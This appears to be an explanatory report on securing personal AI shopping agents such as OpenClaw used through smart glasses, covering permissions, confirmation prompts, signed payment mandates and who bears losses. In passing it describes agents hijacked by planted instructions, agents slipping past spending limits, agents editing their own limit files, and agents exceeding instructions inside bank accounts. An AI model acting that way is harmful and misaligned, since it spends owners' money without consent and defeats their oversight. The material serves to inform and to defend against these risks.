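In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on AI agents. They tell organisations to adopt agents cautiously and never give them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They say organisations should, for now, use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

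On permissions, the agencies recommend:

- giving the agent only the resources, operations and time that the task requires;
- replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- checking authorization for each request instead of only when the agent starts;
- restricting tools to an approved list of regularly checked versions;
- using separate agents for reading and acting;
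- preventing an agent from changing its own privileges.

An agent with a shell, such as OpenClaw, may be able to edit the files that contain its own limits. The owner should therefore keep those files under a separate account, where the agent can't change them, or have another machine enforce the limits.

The agencies wrote for governments and companies, and some of their measures, such as having each agent prove cryptographically that its code is unmodified, are unrealistic at home. Their central advice still applies to a hobbyist. Looking up a drink is a low-risk task, and so is filling a cart if the account can't be used to pay. Giving an agent access to the owner's main inbox and a saved credit card goes well beyond what the agencies recommend. Their advice is based on expert judgement, and the document has no data on how much each measure helps.

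### The cost in usefulness

Good defences can have a fairly small effect on the tasks they still allow. In *ZoneClaw*'s email and chat tests, completed tasks fell from 59 to 55 out of 60. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found that adding defences reduced the average share of legitimate tasks completed from 93% to 89%. Attacks were under way both with and without the defences, so the figures don't show how the defences affect task completion when there is no attack.

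A badly designed limit can make an agent almost useless. On a benchmark called ASB, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that agents completed 88.9% of tasks with its own defence and 3.7% with a rival called Faramesh. The paper is comparing its own defence with a rival's, so the exact gap deserves some caution. Owners would probably soon switch off a defence that let their agent complete so few tasks.

The larger drawback of restricting an agent, which these figures leave out, is that it can do less for its owner. SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, has eight of the 11 system-level defences in the computer-systems comparison, but it is safer partly because it offers fewer features. In VisionClaw's daily-life study, 19% of requests concerned shopping, so an agent restricted to shopping could not have helped with the other 81%. Removing the shell would have taken away a tool that the agent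 used more often than the browser.

An owner could run several agents with different permissions instead of one agent with all of them. A shopping agent could have a browser and an Amazon account without a payment card, while an email agent could read the inbox but not browse. VisionClaw would then need a separate tool for each agent in place of its single `execute` tool. If Gemini sent a request to the wrong agent, the task would usually fail because that agent would lack the access it needed.

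## When should the user have to confirm, and how can that work on glasses?

Limited permissions can keep a shopping agent out of the user's email, but an agent allowed to order one case of energy drink can still order the wrong flavour from an expensive seller. A confirmation can catch such a mistake because the user accepts or refuses the specific action before it takes effect.

### What a confirmation has to establish

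A confirmation should establish what the agent is about to do, who will receive the money or message, how much it will cost, and that the answer comes from the user. European Union rules on online payments already require much of this. The payer must see the amount and the recipient, and the code that authorises the payment becomes invalid if either changes.

The software must also carry out exactly what the user approved. If the model writes the confirmation question, a hijacked model can describe one action and request another. Code outside the model can prevent this by building the question from the pending tool call, holding the call until the user approves it, and then running it unchanged.

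OpenClaw does something similar for shell commands on connected devices. According to openskynet's *Exec approvals*, the documentation for a modified copy of OpenClaw, an approval covers the exact command, its arguments and the folder it runs in, so the agent can't use approval for one command to run another. It is harder to tie an approval to a specific purchase in the browser, because the call awaiting approval is only a click.

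### What a spoken "yes" proves

Suppose the wearer asks the agent to order the drink, and OpenClaw's standing instructions require it to ask before buying. OpenClaw finds the drink and returns its question as text, and Gemini asks aloud, "Shall I go ahead?" When the wearer says yes, Gemini has to write a new call to `execute`, perhaps with the text "Yes, place the order". Mohanadasan explains in *I Put OpenClaw Inside My Ray Ban Meta Glasses. Here Is How* that the VisionClaw app keeps the last 20 messages as context for OpenClaw, so OpenClaw should be able to match the answer to its question.

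This exchange is weak evidence that the wearer approved the purchase. The question didn't mention the product, the seller or the price. The answer could have come from a companion or a loudspeaker, and Gemini's call to OpenClaw would look the same if Gemini had misheard the answer. The wait for the browser makes confusion more likely, because the question may arrive while the wearer is talking to a cashier.

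A read-back is better because it gives the wearer something to check, provided the details come from the actual order and not from the model's memory of the request. Gemini could say, "One case of 24 cans, sugar-free, $38.50, to your home address, on your saved card," which takes about ten seconds. But the wearer can still easily miss a wrong word, and a bystander can still answer.

### A phone, a display or a fingerprint

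A confirmation prompt on the phone can show the product's picture, the seller and the full price. The VisionClaw app is poorly placed to produce this prompt because it has only Gemini's description of the task, and OpenClaw doesn't find the price until it opens the shop's page. The prompt therefore has to come from OpenClaw or the payment service.

A display in the lens lets the wearer read a confirmation request without taking out a phone, though it has room for fewer details. If the wearer still answers by voice, someone else could answer instead. A button on the frame would at least rule out people who aren't touching the glasses.

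A passkey gives the strongest evidence of who answered a confirmation request. It is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses only after a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Neither a web page nor an agent on another machine can supply a fingerprint. But an ordinary passkey login proves only that somebody unlocked the device. To prove that the user approved $38.50 for one case of drinks, the software has to show those details and include them in the data the device signs.

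| Method | What the wearer can check | Evidence of who answered | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I go ahead?" | Nothing specific | A voice near the microphone | One word |
| Spoken read-back | Product, price and recipient, by ear | A voice near the microphone | About ten seconds of listening |
| Prompt on the phone | All the details, with a picture | Somebody holding the unlocked phone | Taking out the phone |
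| Display in the lens | The main details | Depends on whether the wearer answers by voice or touch | A glance and an answer |
| Passkey with details | All the details, if the software shows them | Somebody who can unlock the device | Taking out the phone and touching a sensor |

People who tried VisionClaw wanted a screen for some of this checking. Participants in both studies by Liu and colleagues asked for more feedback so they could review, interrupt or edit the agent's work. One laboratory participant said "you will always have to double check". On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of control at 5.67 with OpenClaw on a phone and 5.08 with VisionClaw, although with 12 people that difference could easily be due to chance.

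Liu and colleagues suggest syncing a phone with the glasses for now, and moving the feedback into the lens as displays improve. They acknowledge that a phone brings back the screen the glasses were supposed to replace. Frequent spoken updates demand the wearer's attention in a way that a small visual cue doesn't.

### What VisionClaw and OpenClaw ask by default

VisionClaw's setup instructions describe no step at which the wearer approves an action. The wearer can interrupt, and Mohanadasan reports that the app can then cancel a call that is still running. Actions therefore go ahead unless the wearer objects, and the wearer often has only seconds to do so. Cancelling also can't recall a message that OpenClaw has already sent.

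Mohanadasan advises users to write strict approval rules into SOUL.md, a file of standing instructions for OpenClaw. This is free and may often work, but the model can fail to apply such a rule, as Varonis's test agent did.

OpenClaw also uses ordinary code to enforce approvals for shell commands. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes them as an extra layer on top of the rules about which tools the agent may use. The machine that would run the command, either the gateway's computer or a connected device, enforces them. An owner can skip them by setting the agent's "elevated" access to "full".

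OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, an unofficial guide, lists three settings for when OpenClaw prompts the owner:

- "off" never prompts and leaves the decision to the written policy;
- "on-miss" prompts only for commands that aren't on the owner's list of allowed ones;
- "always" prompts for every command, including those on the list.

If the general settings and the file on the executing machine disagree, the stricter one applies. An owner can check the combined result by running `openclaw approvals get`.

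If a command needs the user's approval but the companion app isn't available to show the prompt, OpenClaw version 2026.6.9 refuses the command by default, as the online documentation describes. A glasses wearer in a shop may have only the VisionClaw app open, in which case the command fails, which is inconvenient but safe. OpenClaw Playbook says the owner can change this setting so that commands go ahead when nobody answers the prompt, but it advises extreme caution in doing so.

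These approvals would do little to control the energy drink purchase, because they cover shell commands, and adding the drink to the cart or pressing "Buy now" is a browser action. They also don't identify who answered, since openskynet treats everyone who can log in to the gateway as a trusted operator. Its documentation describes approvals as protection against accidental commands and warns that they don't separate one user from another.

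### Frequent prompts and rare ones

The four researchers who wore VisionClaw made about ten requests per active day, and each request led to 3.2 tool calls on average. Asking them to confirm every call would have meant about 32 prompts a day, or roughly 220 on the busiest day, when one of them made 69 requests. Asking only about shell commands would have reduced the average to about ten prompts a day. Shopping made up 19% of requests, so one prompt per shopping request would have meant about two a day, some of them only for price checks.

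Almost all of the 32 daily prompts would concern harmless actions. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, a user would experience one successful injection in about 27 years and see more than 300,000 prompts in that time. The agent's own mistakes are surely more common than successful injections, but a user who had to confirm every step would still mostly learn to press "Allow".

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. But Anthropic saw approval fatigue as a problem and introduced auto mode to reduce the number of prompts.

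Users pay more attention to prompts when they are rare, but then a rule has to decide which actions need one, and a harmful action that the rule doesn't cover goes ahead without confirmation. For most set-ups, OpenClaw Playbook recommends "on-miss", which prompts the owner only when a command isn't on an approved list. Once the owner adds a command to the list, they are no longer asked about it and lose that chance to notice a hijacked agent misusing it.

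Another approach is to ask the user when there is a real choice to make. Morae, a 2025 research system by Peng, Li, Bigham and Pavel for blind and partially sighted people, looks for such choices while an agent works through a website, and pauses so that the user can decide. In their field study, one participant asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning the other flavours or the better-rated options. In a later test on real websites, participants completed more tasks with Morae than with agents such as OpenAI's Operator, and ended up with options closer to their preferences.

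Asking the user to choose, as Morae does, suits the drink request. "The 4-pack or the 24-pack?" is harder to answer without listening than "Shall I go ahead?", because "yes" doesn't answer it. The approach is a weaker defence against an attacker, since Morae relies on a model to recognise that a choice exists, and a hijacked model may not offer one.

### Which actions people reserve for confirmation

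Developers and researchers don't agree on which actions should need confirmation. Hermes, another agent, developed by Nous Research, compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns and asks the user only when one matches. Under the settings in its documentation, the user has 300 seconds to answer. Scheduled jobs and requests from other programs, where nobody is expected to be watching, can't run such commands unless the owner changes the setting. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) suggests asking the user again before a bank transfer or the release of medical records, even when they have already authorised the overall task.

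| Who | What needs the user's approval or check |
|---|---|
| Nous Research | Commands that match a dangerous pattern |
| OpenClaw | Shell commands, depending on the owner's settings |
| Luitel | Possibly bank transfers and the release of medical records |
| VisionClaw's four researchers | Purchases and emails to important contacts, which they checked on a screen |
| Meta's Muse | Each purchase, in the Reuters test |
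| Meta's Rule of Two | Sessions that combine untrusted input, sensitive access and outside actions, unless another reliable check exists |

Only the last row would clearly cover adding a drink to a cart. The others mainly cover actions involving commands, payments, messages and private records, most of which are hard to undo. If the owner followed the VisionClaw researchers' practice, the agent could fill the cart after a spoken request, and the wearer would check the order on a phone before paying.

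A spending limit can reduce the number of confirmations by letting small purchases go ahead without one. But the limit has to be outside the agent's control. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that most of the models that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested got past spending limits the user had set.

### Signed mandates

Even when a user carefully confirms what an agent may do, the shop may not receive that information. Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, using access that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop accepts the order because the agent has valid access to the account and the company that runs the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy.

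Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to attach the user's approval to a purchase through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Other companies can check who signed a mandate and whether anybody has altered it since.

In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, the procedure depends on whether the user is present at the time of purchase. If they are, the shop signs the cart's contents and price. The user then reviews them on a trusted screen and signs a Cart Mandate with a key on their device. The card network and the bank receive a separate Payment Mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

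If the user will be absent, they sign an Intent Mandate beforehand. It describes what the agent may buy, sets conditions such as a maximum price, and expires after a set time. The agent can then buy something that meets those conditions without asking again. A shop that isn't sure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

For the energy drink, the wearer could sign an Intent Mandate on their phone at home that lets the agent buy one case of a named drink within the next week for up to $30, including fees. In the shop, a spoken request would then be enough, and a stray voice could at most trigger a purchase the wearer had already approved. This works best for things people buy repeatedly, because a mandate for a particular product is no use when the wearer picks up something new, and a broader one for "a drink" would also cover the wrong drink.

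The user also has to check that the mandate matches the request. Luitel recommends that the user see and approve a structured version of the limits before the agent starts, and that the agent's provider keep the user's original words. If the provider turns "up to $30 including delivery" into a $30 limit on the product alone, investigators can find the mistake by comparing the two versions.

Signed mandates help only if the agent, the shop and the payment service all support them, and the shop or the payment service checks the mandate before accepting the money. If OpenClaw buys the drink by clicking "Buy now" in a browser with a saved card, nobody signs a mandate, and Amazon receives only the owner's login cookie and an order.

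## Who pays for a wrong purchase, and who may shut the agent out?

An owner who discovers an unwanted order can ask the shop for a refund, dispute the payment with the bank or card company, or try to claim compensation from whoever made the software. The outcome of a payment dispute depends mostly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised, and lawmakers wrote those rules before software could choose what to buy.

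### When a payment counts as authorised

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under both, a payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer made it without authority and the customer gained nothing from it. Regulation Z also recognises apparent authority, which a person can have if the cardholder's conduct makes it look as though they are allowed to use the card.

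*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, sets out how much customers can lose to unauthorised payments. For debit payments, the most is $50 if the customer reports them within two days of discovering them and $500 if they report them within 60 days, with no limit after that. For credit cards, the most is $50, which the major card networks voluntarily waive. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it.

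Regulation E has an exception that matters for agents. If a customer gives someone a card or login and that person goes beyond what the customer allowed, the payments still count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that permission has ended. The exception doesn't apply to a thief who got the card or login through fraud or robbery.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the customer's login does not by itself prove consent. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent with their security details. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, such as a password plus a fingerprint,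 the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

### The agent buys the wrong item

Suppose the owner asks for a case of a sugar-free drink and the agent orders the regular kind. A bank in the US or Europe would probably treat the payment as authorised, because the owner wanted a purchase and gave the agent the means to make it. Keeping the drinks would further weaken the owner's case, because the owner would have benefited from the purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder couldn't claim that another person's spending was unauthorised, because he had received $25 a month for letting that person use his account.

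The order is probably binding as well. Most US states have adopted a model law under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

The owner's best remedy is usually to return the goods. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage. This right doesn't cover some purchases, such as tickets for a particular date. The United States has no general right to return online purchases, so owners there depend on the shop's policy.

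If the owner asked the agent only to fill a cart and it also pressed "Buy now", the owner has a better argument against paying. But if the exception for shared logins applies, it covers an agent that exceeds its instructions in this way.

### A fraudster hijacks the agent

Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent buy gift cards and the attacker collects the codes. The owner never wanted the purchase and received nothing from it, so it looks unauthorised. But the bank can argue that the owner gave the agent access and the agent exceeded its authority. The Consumer Bankers Association says this is unresolved under Regulation E, and considers it "at best, unclear" whether connecting an agent to a credit card gives the agent authority under Regulation Z.

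The exception is hard to apply partly because it covers access the customer gives to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Someone who gives a bank login to Meta's Muse has arguably given it to Meta, while someone who runs OpenClaw at home has arguably given it to nobody, because the agent is just a tool. On that reading, the attacker started the payment without receiving access from the owner, so the owner should be protected. The same reading hurts the owner when the agent makes its own mistake, because a payment made with the owner's faulty tool looks like the owner's payment.

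In the EU, the dispute would more likely be about gross negligence. A bank could argue that no careful person would give their login to an experimental agent that reads strangers' web pages. American customers are better protected on this point, because Regulation E doesn't let a bank increase their liability for carelessness.

### The agent pays twice

A customer can dispute the second charge as an error if a shop charges twice for a single order. But if the agent places two orders because the first confirmation never arrived, the bank sees two valid purchases, and the owner has to cancel or return one of them.

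A dishonest seller may also ask for a second payment for the same goods, as in the tests where Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. An owner who paid by card can ask for a chargeback, in which the card company takes the money back from the seller, but would have to show that the second payment bought nothing. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may instead pay with digital currencies, and that chargebacks and the federal limits on losses may not apply to those payments.

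### Bank terms that make the customer responsible

Several banks have tried to settle these questions through their contracts. In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, including errors and actions the customer had forbidden. If the login then leaks and another person or agent uses it, Citi treats that as authorised too. Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent followed its instructions.

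Under these terms, the customer would pay for a wrong transfer, a hijack or a duplicate payment. But the clause on agents' errors makes an exception for applicable law, and federal law doesn't let customers sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* also notes that a warning in a contract doesn't automatically make the customer responsible for every loss. A customer who gives up on a claim after reading the agreement may therefore lose money they were legally entitled to recover.

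Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises a similar change that took effect on 24 November. The bank may treat an agent's requests "as if they came directly from you" and may block particular tools. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the full terms, adds that customers must withdraw an agent's access themselves, keep proof of this and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank.

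The change is smaller than the headlines suggested. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated unwanted transactions by a human helper as authorised by the customer, unless the law prohibited this. The duty to notify the bank also resembles Regulation E's exception. The demand for evidence is new, and Realtid reports that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to make it. A bank spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when that access ends. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

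An OpenClaw owner might use a dated notice of a password change as evidence that they withdrew the agent's access, because no company runs the agent and so none can confirm that its access has ended.

These agreements cover the banks' websites and apps. An agent that buys drinks on Amazon with a saved Citi credit card never logs in to Citi, so a dispute over the purchase would fall under the card agreement and Regulation Z instead. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) suggests that banks consider adding clauses on agents to their card agreements too, so this difference may not last.

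### American Express, and what a signed record can't do

American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* The article gives no conditions or limits, so owners would need to check whether the protection covers every agent or only those that American Express has approved. If it covers only approved agents, a purchase OpenClaw makes by clicking through a shop with a saved card may not qualify.

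Other companies have limited the possible loss without agreeing to pay for it. Robinhood, the investment app, has accounts for agents with separate funds, limits and a kill switch, but the customer still bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what the buyer approved, but Luitel points out that it doesn't specify who bears the loss. It also doesn't set how long each company must keep its records or how a customer can obtain them. A buyer could therefore hold a signed record proving that the agent broke a price limit and still have no right to a refund under the protocol. The record would help mainly as evidence in a claim under payment law, a card network's rules or a contract.

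The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would improve the evidence about a wrong purchase but not settle who pays for it. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would have the standards agency NIST identify ways to verify that a user authorised an agent. Luitel objects that it doesn't expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment. NIST's project on agent identity starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

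### Agents inside bank accounts

On 22 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that American banks had found AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Some agents had contacted bank call centres, and some appeared to do more than customers had asked. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking such agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money.

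International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that customers had shared their logins in many of the cases Axios described. An Axios reporter told CBS News that other interactions suggested some agents had got in without permission, according to Blaze Media (2026). Nobody has published a count of either kind of case.

The claim that agents ignored their instructions is also hard to assess. Mother Jones reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish an agent acting for a customer from one that has gone rogue. A bank sees the clicks in an account but not the customer's request, so it can seldom know what the agent was supposed to do. Agents can exceed their instructions, as the gym booking showed, but these reports rely mostly on unnamed sources and don't establish how often this happened in bank accounts.

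This table shows how the banks' responses differ. It combines summaries from National Law Review and EURweb with *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* from International Business Times UK.

| Institution | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars them from logging in with customers' credentials, but allows read-only data through services such as Plaid. From January 2027, it treats whatever an agent does with a customer's access as authorised |
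| Citi | Bars them from logging in or making transactions, but allows limited read-only access through approved services |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms, where it says it has seen no rogue agents |
| Bank of America | Restricts them, and wants a person to authorise money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, and is developing connections that can't move money |
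| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, but may block particular tools |
| PNC | From December 2026, bars them from making transactions without its permission |

The number of attempts may be small. Schwab's chief executive put the figure at his company between 10 and 20 a week.

### Should banks support agents the customer chooses?

Responding to the Axios report, the investor David Sacks said most of the activity was customers sharing credentials so that agents could act for them. He accepted that this might break the banks' terms but said it was "in no way" a cyberattack. He thinks banks should support agents directed by their users. His example, quoted by Blaze Media, is Muse's authorised connection to American Express, which lets users grant, limit and withdraw access.

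Sacks also called read-only access a sensible interim step and put full access with a customer's login in a different risk category. He and the banks therefore disagree less about passwords than about whether banks should build a safer way for agents to make payments.

The banks have a financial reason to delay. An agent could move idle money out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate that paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion held in non-interest-bearing deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost them $47 billion a year. The banks are also building their own assistants, and Citi's new terms exempt AI tools that Citi provides. The security argument has merit despite these interests, because a bank can't separately limit or record what an agent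 does with the customer's password.

The law gives Americans little help if a company refuses to let their agent connect. A 2024 rule would have required banks to share account data with services that customers authorise, but a court blocked its enforcement, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now rewriting it. Even the original rule gave agents no general right to move money.

PSD2 goes further by requiring EU banks to let licensed services start payments with the customer's consent. An OpenClaw agent on someone's home computer has no such licence, so an EU bank need not give it this access.

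### Why shops block agents

Shops have similar worries about security and control. Criminals could use agents to make fraudulent purchases and refund claims on a large scale, and a shop can't easily tell those agents from ones acting for honest customers. Shops also lose some influence over customers who use agents, because someone who sends an agent to buy one energy drink won't see the advertisements or suggested snacks.

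Amazon has technical blocks against Muse, according to National Law Review, which also lists Delta and Yelp among the companies that shut agents out. Blaze Media adds Kohl's and United Airlines, and reports that Amazon directs shoppers to its own Alexa assistant. Like the banks, Amazon has a product that competes with the agents it refuses.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has an agent that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same access as the user, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising.

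In March 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a preliminary order against Comet. She found that Comet had users' permission to enter their accounts but probably lacked Amazon's, which the law also required. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither decision was a final ruling on whether a customer's permission is enough.

### An agent that looks like its owner

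An OpenClaw agent that fills a cart using the owner's login cookie doesn't identify itself, so Amazon has to detect it from its behavior. That may keep it from being blocked for a while, but it resembles the conduct Amazon complained about in Perplexity's Comet browser. If courts accept that an agent needs the shop's permission, an OpenClaw owner would face the same legal objection as Perplexity. Amazon would be more likely to block the agent or suspend the account than to sue a hobbyist over a small purchase.

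Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. An agent that identified itself this way would be easier to block, but a shop could also give it narrower access than its owner has.

Hiding the agent also makes a later dispute harder, because Amazon and the card company would have records of an ordinary purchase. The owner could use OpenClaw's logs to show that a planted instruction caused the purchase. But if the same thing happened in a Citi bank account, the logs would also show that the owner had let an agent in, which Citi's terms treat as authorization.

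### What the software's makers promise

OpenClaw's developers publish it under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that provides software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the developers' liability for damage. An owner whose agent buys forty cans by mistake is therefore unlikely to recover the money from the developers.

Meta sells the glasses and supplies the toolkit, but it didn't write VisionClaw or OpenClaw. A hardware warranty typically covers defects and wouldn't pay for an order placed by someone else's software. To claim from Meta, the owner would probably have to show that a fault in Meta's product caused the loss. That would be difficult because Gemini identified the can and OpenClaw chose the listing.

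New EU rules on product liability cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim compensation under the rules for injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for money wasted on a purchase.

Claiming against the company behind a commercial agent isn't much easier. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium thought consumers might have claims against a company if its agent harmed them, but doubted that many would pursue small ones. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and most online services' terms require arbitration, which prevents customers from bringing a class action.
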